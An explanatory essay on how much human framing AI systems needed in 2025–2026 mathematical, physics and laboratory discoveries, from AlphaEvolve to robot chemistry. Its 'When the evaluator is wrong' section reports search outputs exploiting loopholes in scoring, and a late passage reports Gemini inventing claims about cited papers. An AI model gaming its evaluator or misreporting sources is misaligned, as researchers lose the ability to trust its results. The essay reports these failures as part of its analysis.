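Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the known results may already be the best possible, so matching one isn't necessarily a failure. Some of the improvements were tiny. On a problem of Paul Erdős about the overlap of two sets, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found some aspects of AlphaEvolve particularly impressive, but he has also questioned the significance of some of its mathematical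 results and criticised hype in what has been published about them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to 67 problems, both solved and unsolved. The team included the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Wagner had also worked on AlphaEvolve itself, so this was the time needed by people who knew the system well. The team expects that a conventional computer search would usually take significantly longer to set up from scratch, but it did not measure this.

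The computing could be cheap too. On one problem about functions, runs with a small language model beat the published bound for a few dollars in model costs. This was possible because the language model wrote search programs instead of proposing each candidate itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to the model could lead to millions of candidates.

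The method suits problems that ask for an object with some property as large or as small as possible, especially when a small change to the object makes a small change to the score. It often helps with only one side of a question, because an example can show that a quantity reaches at least 10, but no number of examples can show that it never goes higher. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve good at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but had taken too much work to find. They doubt it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

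For one of the problems, a sequence of AI systems produced a proof. The team wanted small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite grids whose side is a prime number. AlphaEvolve proposed a construction after scoring its attempts on many large primes. Another DeepMind system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof covering the whole infinite family, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, the proof assistant. This worked in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

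The same study contains strong evidence that expert advice still mattered. AlphaEvolve's results were always much better when a specialist in the problem used it. On a close relative of the Kakeya problem, its first attempts fell well short of the best known construction. The team then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. The results improved at once and eventually matched the known size to leading order. Such a hint is available only when somebody has already solved the problem or has a good guess at the answer.

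### When the evaluator is wrong

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including answers that exploit a mistake in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that tested a condition at a limited number of points when the problem required it to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only a thousand evenly spaced values, a program can get an excellent score with a function that drops below zero between them. Another cause was scoring that relied partly on cheap language models, whose judgements were unreliable.

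Matrix multiplication is unusually safe from loopholes in the evaluator, because an exact decomposition either adds up to T or it doesn't, and checking takes little time. In problems with infinitely many conditions, the evaluator often has to be approximate, and then someone has to notice and close any loopholes.

Even a correct evaluator can guide the search poorly. In one problem in the study, the goal was to find cylinders that all touch one another. The search was faster and did better when the team scored the distances between the cylinders rather than using the more obvious count of touching cylinders, which gives no credit for a near miss. A score may also lead the search to trivial solutions, and the team had to design evaluators to avoid this.

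These difficulties help explain why *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports much longer preparation. It found that specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if writing an evaluator takes hours but finding out what it should measure takes much longer. Many of the 67 problems came from the literature with a quantity to optimise already defined, so much of the work of finding out what to measure had been done before preparation began.

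### How much of the setup disappeared

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| **The question** | Fewer multiplications, chosen by people | The same |
| **The form of the answer** | Triples of small whole numbers, played as moves in a game | A search program that outputs triples of whole or half numbers, complex ones included |
| **The data or training** | 5 million synthetic examples, a purpose-built network and a week of training | No new training; a standard optimiser as the starting program |
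| **The evaluator** | One point lost per move and an exact test for zero, written by people | Fewest multiplications and share of successful starts, written by people |
| **The judgement that the result mattered** | Already settled by the long search for something better than Strassen's method | The same |

AlphaEvolve did not need AlphaTensor's game, custom network, synthetic data or training. The third part of the claim about human framing, that each new problem requires retraining, is therefore false in this case and for a wide range of other mathematical problems. The language models needed enormous amounts of training beforehand, but DeepMind did not have to repeat it for each problem.

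With AlphaEvolve, people still chose the question and built the task, but building it took much less work than for AlphaTensor. Mathematicians devised the tensor formulation used in both cases, and AlphaEvolve received it in the starting program. The division of labour is the same in uses of the system in 2026. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns software for computing on encrypted data, a programmer provides the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator. Customers of the commercial version likewise provide working code and their own measures of success, according to Google Cloud's documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

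Once people have built a task of this kind, other systems can use it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) provides unsolved problems that any model can attempt, with automatic checks for the answers.

The evaluator is now the hardest part of the setup, and it limits where the method applies. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve needs a score it can compute thousands of times. In mathematics this requirement is weakening, as general-purpose models have begun to prove theorems without an evaluator built for the problem.

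## General-purpose models on open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics

In 2026, general-purpose language models produced proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in one case since 1859. The laboratories do not mention training aimed at any one of these problems, so the proofs are the strongest evidence so far that a new kind of problem does not require a new model. People's contributions ranged from a sentence typed by a non-mathematician to weeks of direction by a professional mathematician.

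### A non-mathematician's prompt

The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number s and returns another. When the real part of s is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to other values of s by a standard method. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose positions determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its average. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros lie on one vertical line, where the real part of s is exactly ½. Mathematicians could not prove this for every zero, but they had proved it for at least 41.6 per cent of them.

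In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which are agents it started and briefed itself. Two developed the key ideas, 13 supplied those two with ideas, 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The work took 31 million output tokens (word fragments generated by the model).

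The proof joins two existing lines of work. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but they assumed that the hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh have since removed that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a paper by Bombieri from 2000. It set up a quadratic form, an expression that, like x² − y², is positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off the line give negative ones. Claude then used two totals to show that the form has many directions. The simplest inequality of this type says that for r non-zero numbers λ₁, …, λᵣ,

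r ≥ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)² / (λ₁² + … + λᵣ²).

Someone who knows only the sum and the sum of the squares can therefore show that there are many numbers without finding any of them.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a subagent that worked alone for three and a half hours on one step. Claude, not a person, had briefed it to develop a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the brief had not suggested.

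Claude also had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether it was already known. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the argument, two outside specialists examined the paper, and a third Anthropic employee worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that an independent proof by a different method has since reached the same bounds, so the result seems correct.

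The accounts of Sumner's role differ slightly. Anthropic's post describes his input as mostly encouragement ("keep going"), while the paper, which names Claude (2026) as its author, says that he posed the problem and "guided the investigation". He seems to have supplied no mathematics in either account. He did decide to continue the work after 650 failures, and Anthropic thinks his messages helped the model past its initial doubts that it could make progress. Nobody had asked for a better bound on the share of zeros, which Claude found while attempting something harder, but the share was already a well-known measure of progress.

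### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid. The right side gives the effects of pressure, viscosity (ν) and any outside force (f), and the second equation means that the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. The official statement has four versions. A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D require an example of blow-up and allow a smooth outside force.

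On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what its staff did:

1. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. They gave versions A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others.
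3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, by finding a blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups.
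5. They switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

A group of some 10,000 agents had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the launch. It describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, some 4,000 times as many as the zeta result, and company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

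The staff chose the intermediate problem, reassigned the workers and circulated the findings. None of this required them to contribute new mathematics, but it amounts to managing a research group. They did not need to know in advance which version of the problem could be solved, because they could try them all.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce blow-up with rough, irregular forces. According to Scientific American, they realised that the often neglected force term might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working privately and not for Anthropic, spent about a year extending this work to smooth forces with the help of Claude and Codex. In mid-August they obtained a forced blow-up for the Euler equations, and they published it the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's agents could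 read a cached copy of the internet, which may well have included the earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing a rumour about his and Alpöge's progress. OpenAI agrees that the rumour turned out to be about them, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. In its post, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but that this was unlikely. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the company says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders cannot settle this, but even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour was useful because it suggested that problems of this difficulty were within reach.

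The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time evaluating the proof and assigning credit. Independent review of the 166-page proof was still incomplete in late September. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it soon afterwards, before anyone outside their team had checked it.

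### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anthropic had not expected the techniques from August to lead to such a proof, and few others had expected one either. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and experienced forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

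Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the chronology in Alpöge's four-page note. He began serious work on 6 October by adapting existing methods, and by 20 October he was trying other approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes. On 15 November, combining several methods gave the breakthrough. A day later, the result extended to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions. Alpöge says that he set the direction, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also admits that the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not yet fully understand.

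The larger result therefore had more expert direction than the smaller one in August. It is hard to tell how much the result depended on that direction from a short note by one of the two participants. He did not specify in the note which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### What a Lean certificate covers

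Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and no person has read it in full. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is also code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof against it. This check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on anyone understanding why it works.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result within a day, on four grounds. Mathlib, the community's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers, one of which needed only about three minutes, accepted an exported copy of the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

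A certificate of this kind covers only the formal proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore probably holds, but no machine has verified the paper that people are trying to learn from.

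People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. They had done this in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI asked five physicists to do it for the first half of another Millennium problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. The physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November, about two weeks after the announcement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but do not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Anthropic's claim in November to have proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, also came with a Lean proof. No mathematician had checked it when CHIP's *Claude zmierzył się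 z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat* (2026) reported the claim.

Translating mathematics into Lean used to be slow specialist work, but models now do much of it. Anthropic had Claude formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Staff occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

### Counting the failures

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outside checks have so far provided more evidence about a few prominent results than about the collection as a whole, so 722 is better read as a count of manuscripts than of confirmed theorems.

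Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems the model attempted. AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI helped create, has asked companies to say how they select problems. It also wants them to provide formal proofs and publish in repositories they do not control, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

Paul Erdős's open problems are useful here because the list predates the models. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved one of the better-known problems, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The record on a whole batch is less impressive, with 2 of 68 Erdős problems (about 3 per cent) solved within the fixed budget in Epoch AI's FrontierMath run.

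Google DeepMind ran a proof-search agent on 353 Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean. *Who verifies the verifier?*, a commentary on the study, points out that this selects for problems that are easy to express in Lean. The unit distance conjecture was not among the 353, and its disproof relies on number theory that Lean's library barely covers. A success rate on the 353 would therefore be weak evidence about Erdős problems in general.

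AI can solve a low share of open problems overall and still have spectacular successes on a few. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem, more than any benchmark would allow for each item. Even its September run, which started with six open Millennium problems, reported a solution to one, but staff took agents off the other five, so it was hardly a fair test of those.

### Calculations and theories in physics

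Some problems in theoretical physics are calculations that people know how to do in principle but cannot complete. In particle physics, theorists often calculate in successive approximations, numbered by "loops", and each further loop makes the work much harder. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the former physicist von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do such a calculation, which he chose because the obstacle was the amount of computation rather than a missing idea. Claude completed it, at nine loops, about a month later.

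Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) makes a larger claim. One of the two problems involves the modular bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions to narrow down which quantum theories are possible. The other concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which a black hole replaces a gas of particles as the most likely state of a certain curved space. Theorists can study this through a matching quantum theory without gravity. Near the transition, the behaviour of that theory depends on an expression of the form

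a|u|² + b|u|⁴,

where u is zero in the phase with no black hole. As the temperature rises, a falls below zero. If b is positive, u then grows gradually from zero, and if b is negative, u jumps. Theorists knew that the change is abrupt when the particles interact strongly, but for weak interactions they needed the sign of b, and nobody had managed to calculate it since the question arose in 2003.

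Claude obtained b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures the strength of the interaction, so the transition is abrupt there too. According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), a physicist set the task and checked the result against known special cases. Several copies of the model worked on separate parts, and independent programs and methods confirmed most of their results. One group of coefficients came from a single method, though the authors estimate that any error in them would not change the sign of b. Referees have not yet reviewed the preprint, and the result does not show that the transition stays abrupt at every strength in between.

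In a preprint of 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford University, proposed a quantum theory of gravity, for which there is no agreed test. He had worked on it for months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. In Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he says that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while such agents help with calculations, alternative approaches and the review of arguments.

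The physicist Oppenheim (2026) argues in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the preprint does not come close to establishing such a theory. The preprint converts the variables of a classical theory into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim finds that it sidesteps or assumes away the problems that stalled the earlier work. Others quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* were harsher, and one called the preprint useless nonsense. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri noted that it contains work that would once have taken years. If Oppenheim is right, the main weakness is in the starting assumptions, which were the human part of the collaboration. The model developed them much further than one person could have in the same time.

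Another preprint written with Astra fell between these cases. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used the model to extend a 1998 method for putting certain particles on a lattice, a grid that stands in for continuous space. In an account quoted in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post about the preprint, Craig says he proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts. He says Astra led the final proof and carried out tests that he and his colleagues proposed, including checks in Lean. Craig had apparently never published on lattice theory before, so the model also supplied expertise he lacked.

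### Old questions and a ready evaluator

| | Zeta zeros | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis | Black-hole transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The question** | Sumner asked for the full hypothesis; Claude ended up with a partial result | Staff listed the problems, then narrowed them to one | An existing conjecture; Alpöge chose the approach | A physicist assigned it |
| **The form of the answer** | Left open | A proof or disproof of the official statement | A Lean proof of Mathlib's statement | The value of one coefficient |
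| **The data or training** | None reported for this problem | None reported for this problem, though general training continued | None reported for this problem | None reported for this problem |
| **The evaluator** | Subagents and numerical checks, then people and Lean | Lean, after the agents had a proof | Lean and independent checkers | Independent programs and known special cases |
| **The judgement that the result mattered** | Mathematicians, long before | The same | The same | Physicists, since 2003 |

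People had framed all these problems long before any model worked on them, so the results barely weaken the first part of the claim about human framing, that people choose the questions. They do more to weaken the second part, that people must build the task. Matrix multiplication was also an old and precisely stated problem in 2022, yet DeepMind still had to turn it into a game before AlphaTensor could work on it. In 2026 the statement that mathematicians had written for one another was enough. This helps only where such a statement exists, and quantum gravity has no agreed condition that a successful theory would have to meet.

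In the zeta and Navier–Stokes work, the agents found a proof first and the Lean version came afterwards. This counts against the sceptic's further objection that Lean gives mathematics a ready evaluator that other sciences lack. During the zeta search, the agents checked their work with numerical tests and by having subagents review one another's arguments, whereas AlphaEvolve needed a score for every attempt. Lean may have played a larger part in the search for the Riemann hypothesis, where the only complete proof is the Lean code.

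A stronger version of this objection is that if the same framing, "here is a statement, return a proof", covers both prime numbers and fluids, they belong to one problem class, and success in both doesn't show that a model can move to a new class. The physics calculations are some evidence that it can, since their answers were numbers and were checked without Lean. But a computer can still work on those problems from start to finish without waiting for an experiment.

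## Robot laboratories, from yeast genetics to new chemical reactions

When only an experiment can check an answer, people have to build a laboratory as well as define the task. Robots must handle the samples, and software must turn instrument readings into a judgment about the answer that the next step can use. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. Four later systems, two that study yeast and two that make chemical compounds, show what this preparation involves and how much of it can be reused for a second problem.

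### Adam and the missing genes of yeast

Yeast carries out some chemical reactions for which biologists know the enzyme (the protein that speeds the reaction up) but not the gene that encodes it. Adam, a robot scientist designed by King's team, looked for these genes. Its designers gave it a model of yeast metabolism, written in logic, that recorded which reactions turn which compounds into which others. One cycle went roughly as follows:

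1. Adam took an enzyme with no known gene and searched databases for genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
2. It looked for yeast genes with similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E".
3. From the model, it deduced how a yeast strain without that gene should grow when its food contained particular compounds.
4. It chose experiments that would separate the competing hypotheses. Robots then grew the strains and measured their growth.
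5. It raised or lowered the probability of each hypothesis according to the results.

The fourth step saves the most laboratory time. If genes A and B are both candidates, growing a strain without A helps to decide between them, because only one hypothesis predicts a change in growth. Both predict the same growth for ordinary yeast, so growing that would not help.

*The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on Adam, reports tests of 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. The tests supported 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence, and the team checked some of the conclusions by hand. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles.

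Adam chose its own experiments, but only from a range its designers had fixed. Every hypothesis linked a gene to an enzyme, and every test measured growth. Adam could not have expressed a question about how a protein folds in its logic or tested one with its equipment.

The team built a second robot, Eve, for the early stages of drug discovery. It screened chemical compounds and used machine learning to decide which to test next, with less emphasis on explicit hypotheses than Adam. King says Eve applied the same general philosophy as Adam. The transfer was modest, though, because the robot, the tests and much of the reasoning were new.

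### A-Lab's disputed compounds

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robot laboratory, A-Lab, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, with help from calculations by GNoME, the crystal-search system. A-Lab had to find a recipe for each compound but did not choose which ones to make.

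A-Lab used only one method, the solid-state reaction, which means mixing powders and heating them. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and the temperature. After the robots made a sample, an instrument recorded how it scattered X-rays, and other software estimated which compounds it contained. If the sample had too little of the target compound, the system tried another recipe.

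A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 of its 58 targets, according to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*. That is about six experiments per target. Yan Zeng, one of the developers, said a person usually needs a day or two for one or two experiments of this kind, and estimated the efficiency gain at 50 to 100 times.

The total of 41 depended on how the software interpreted the X-ray patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues reviewed each product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

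The critics also objected that the predictions assumed each element has its own positions in the crystal, whereas in a real crystal two similar metals may share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have the same composition and very similar X-ray patterns, but the disordered one is often already known to chemists. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of this kind.

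Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the work had shown what an autonomous laboratory can do. A more recent article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, gives a lower total of 36 out of 57 specified materials, and does not describe them as new.

Whether A-Lab made its targets is a separate question from whether they were new, and a robot that can reliably make a known compound is still useful. But counting a failed synthesis as a success is especially harmful in a closed loop, because the system stops searching for a working recipe and may use the false result to plan the next synthesis.

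One precaution is to measure each product in two independent ways. A robotic system at the University of Liverpool uses nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about a molecule's structure, and mass spectrometry, which indicates its mass. Andrew Cooper, who leads the Liverpool team, says in Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis* that false positives and false negatives are otherwise quite easy to get.

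### Yeast again, with a language model

King is also the senior author of a 2026 study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, published in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface. The study returns to yeast, but people wrote less of the reasoning by hand. The researchers assembled about 60,000 structured relations covering yeast's traits, physiology and metabolism, then applied inductive logic programming, which searches a body of facts for general rules and states them in logic.

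The search produced 735 logic programs, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Combining these with measurements of the compounds inside yeast cells gave 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The team used a language model only after this, to design experiments that suited the equipment and translate them into instructions for the robots. They did not let it reason freely from the literature, because such models can give inconsistent answers and make unsupported claims.

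People chose which hypotheses to test, covering five of the amino acids. The robots added each amino acid to yeast under chemical stress and tracked its growth, and a mass spectrometer then analyzed the cells' contents. Arginine worsened caffeine's effect on growth more than expected from their separate effects. Glutamate made cells more sensitive to the compound spermine, but it did not build up inside them, although the system had predicted it would, so the proposed explanation was probably wrong. Arginine also failed to protect the yeast from lithium.

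The most interesting result, that aminoadipate helps yeast grow in formic acid, came from another failure. The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from the acid, but the experiment did not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the software, where a statistical model ranked the compounds that might explain resistance. It pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast makes on the way to the amino acid lysine. In the next experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The team believes nobody had shown this effect before.

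All hypotheses, protocols, prompts and results, including failures, went into one database. When the system later proposed that proline might protect against formic acid, the database already contained relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. These contradicted the hypothesis, so it became a low priority for the laboratory. An experiment done for one question had answered another, which is a small but practical form of transfer.

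People still set the loop's scientific scope and safety limits, carried sample plates between workstations and restocked supplies. A better robot could take over carrying plates, which needs no scientific judgement, but choosing five amino acids out of 16 may well need some. That choice also matters more than it might seem from the large number of hypotheses, because the laboratory tested only a small part of the 1,933. The hypotheses were fairly simple and concerned interactions between chemicals. King himself says that people remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

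### A chemistry laboratory built for an AI user

Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, built its laboratory assuming that an AI system would be the main user. Its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that ordinary laboratory procedures are designed around people, and that automating one step tends to create a bottleneck at the next. The company therefore developed the equipment, chemistry models and control software together, under the name Maria.

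*How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (Molecule.one, 2025) describes a bet, made three years earlier, that automated chemistry was a learning problem that more data would solve. By October 2025 the laboratory had run over 200,000 tiny reactions in twelve months and was running 12,000 a week. This work came before both of the projects in which a general-purpose model proposed the research.

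The first project used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and had the open-ended goal of improving one of several important reaction classes. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Byrski says that scientists wrote the prompts and the model proposed the topic, a difficult version of a reaction called Chan–Lam coupling. The model also suggested that a mild oxidant such as TEMPO would help. Maria then ran 10,080 reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, and when chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, 11 gave higher yields.

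According to Molecule.one's website, the AI picked the research area and rated the proposals. OpenAI adds that people wrote the prompts used to steer the model and grade the proposals, and selected which proposals to test. The model had a real choice of topic, but within limits that people had set.

### Deleting a nitrogen atom

The second project began on 2 October 2026 and combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Within three days, the system had an idea for a reaction and a detailed plan. It wanted to remove a single nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule and join the two sides directly. If R and R′ stand for the rest of each starting molecule, the steps are

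R–NH₂ + R′–CHO → R–NH–CH₂–R′ → R–CH₂–R′.

An amine and an aldehyde, two common types of compound, first join through a nitrogen atom. Deleting the nitrogen leaves a bond between two carbon atoms, a feature of many drugs. The plan was to do everything in one vessel (a one-pot reaction), which keeps costs down.

Press accounts disagree about who chose this goal. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports that the researchers set the task of removing a nitrogen atom, while Inc. Russia reports that they let the system choose a promising direction. According to IT之家 and UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, people asked for a valuable new reagent and a one-pot method, and the system proposed removing a nitrogen atom.

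In Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the team briefly states that Gemini and Maria "conceived and validated" the process. The word "conceived" counts against the Ukrainian account and fits the others. Most likely, people decided what kind of result they wanted and the system chose the reaction, though the statement is too short to rule out further guidance. The system had picked something chemists already valued, as the team calls this kind of precise editing a "holy grail" of organic chemistry.

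On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots started two days later. The reactions gave some promising intermediate products, but almost none lost the nitrogen as intended. Chemists analysed the products and traced the problem to two starting ingredients that reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. Nearly every experiment contained both ingredients.

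The batch of 384 experiments was a less thorough test than its size suggests, because almost all of them included the same incompatible pair and so repeated one mistake. One experiment that left out the pair worked, so the batch was still worth running.

The chemists did some follow-up tests themselves, then had Gemini and Maria plan a new round that replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the laboratory ran seven complete one-pot reactions, and six gave the desired product. By 1 November, the team had shown that the method worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

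The project produced 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The trade report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. A compound's absence from them is reasonable evidence that it is hard to buy, but not that it is useful. The method's low cost may matter more, since its reagent is more than ten times cheaper than a specialised alternative. Nobody has yet tested the process at industrial scale.

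The researchers do not propose to leave such work entirely to the system, which missed the incompatible ingredients and invented claims about papers it cited. "Validated" overstates the machines' part, because chemists found the fault that had ruined the first round and did some of the checking by hand.

The accounts of the two projects do not mention retraining GPT-5.4 or Gemini for its reaction. Maria moved from improving a reaction that bonds carbon to nitrogen to making a bond between two carbons, with a different company's model generating the ideas. The second project evidently reused much of the preparation from the first, although both involved small-scale reactions in the same kind of laboratory.

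| | Adam | A-Lab | Chalmers system | Maria with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The question** | The team asked which genes encode certain enzymes | The team listed the compounds to make | The team set the scope; the system proposed interactions | People asked for a reagent and a one-pot method; the system probably chose the reaction |
| **The form of the answer** | A gene paired with an enzyme | A recipe and a sample | An effect of a compound on stressed yeast | A reaction that works on many starting compounds |
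| **The data or training** | A logical model of metabolism and gene databases | Published recipes and computed crystals | 60,000 relations, with rules learned from them | A general-purpose model and a chemistry platform with its own reaction data |
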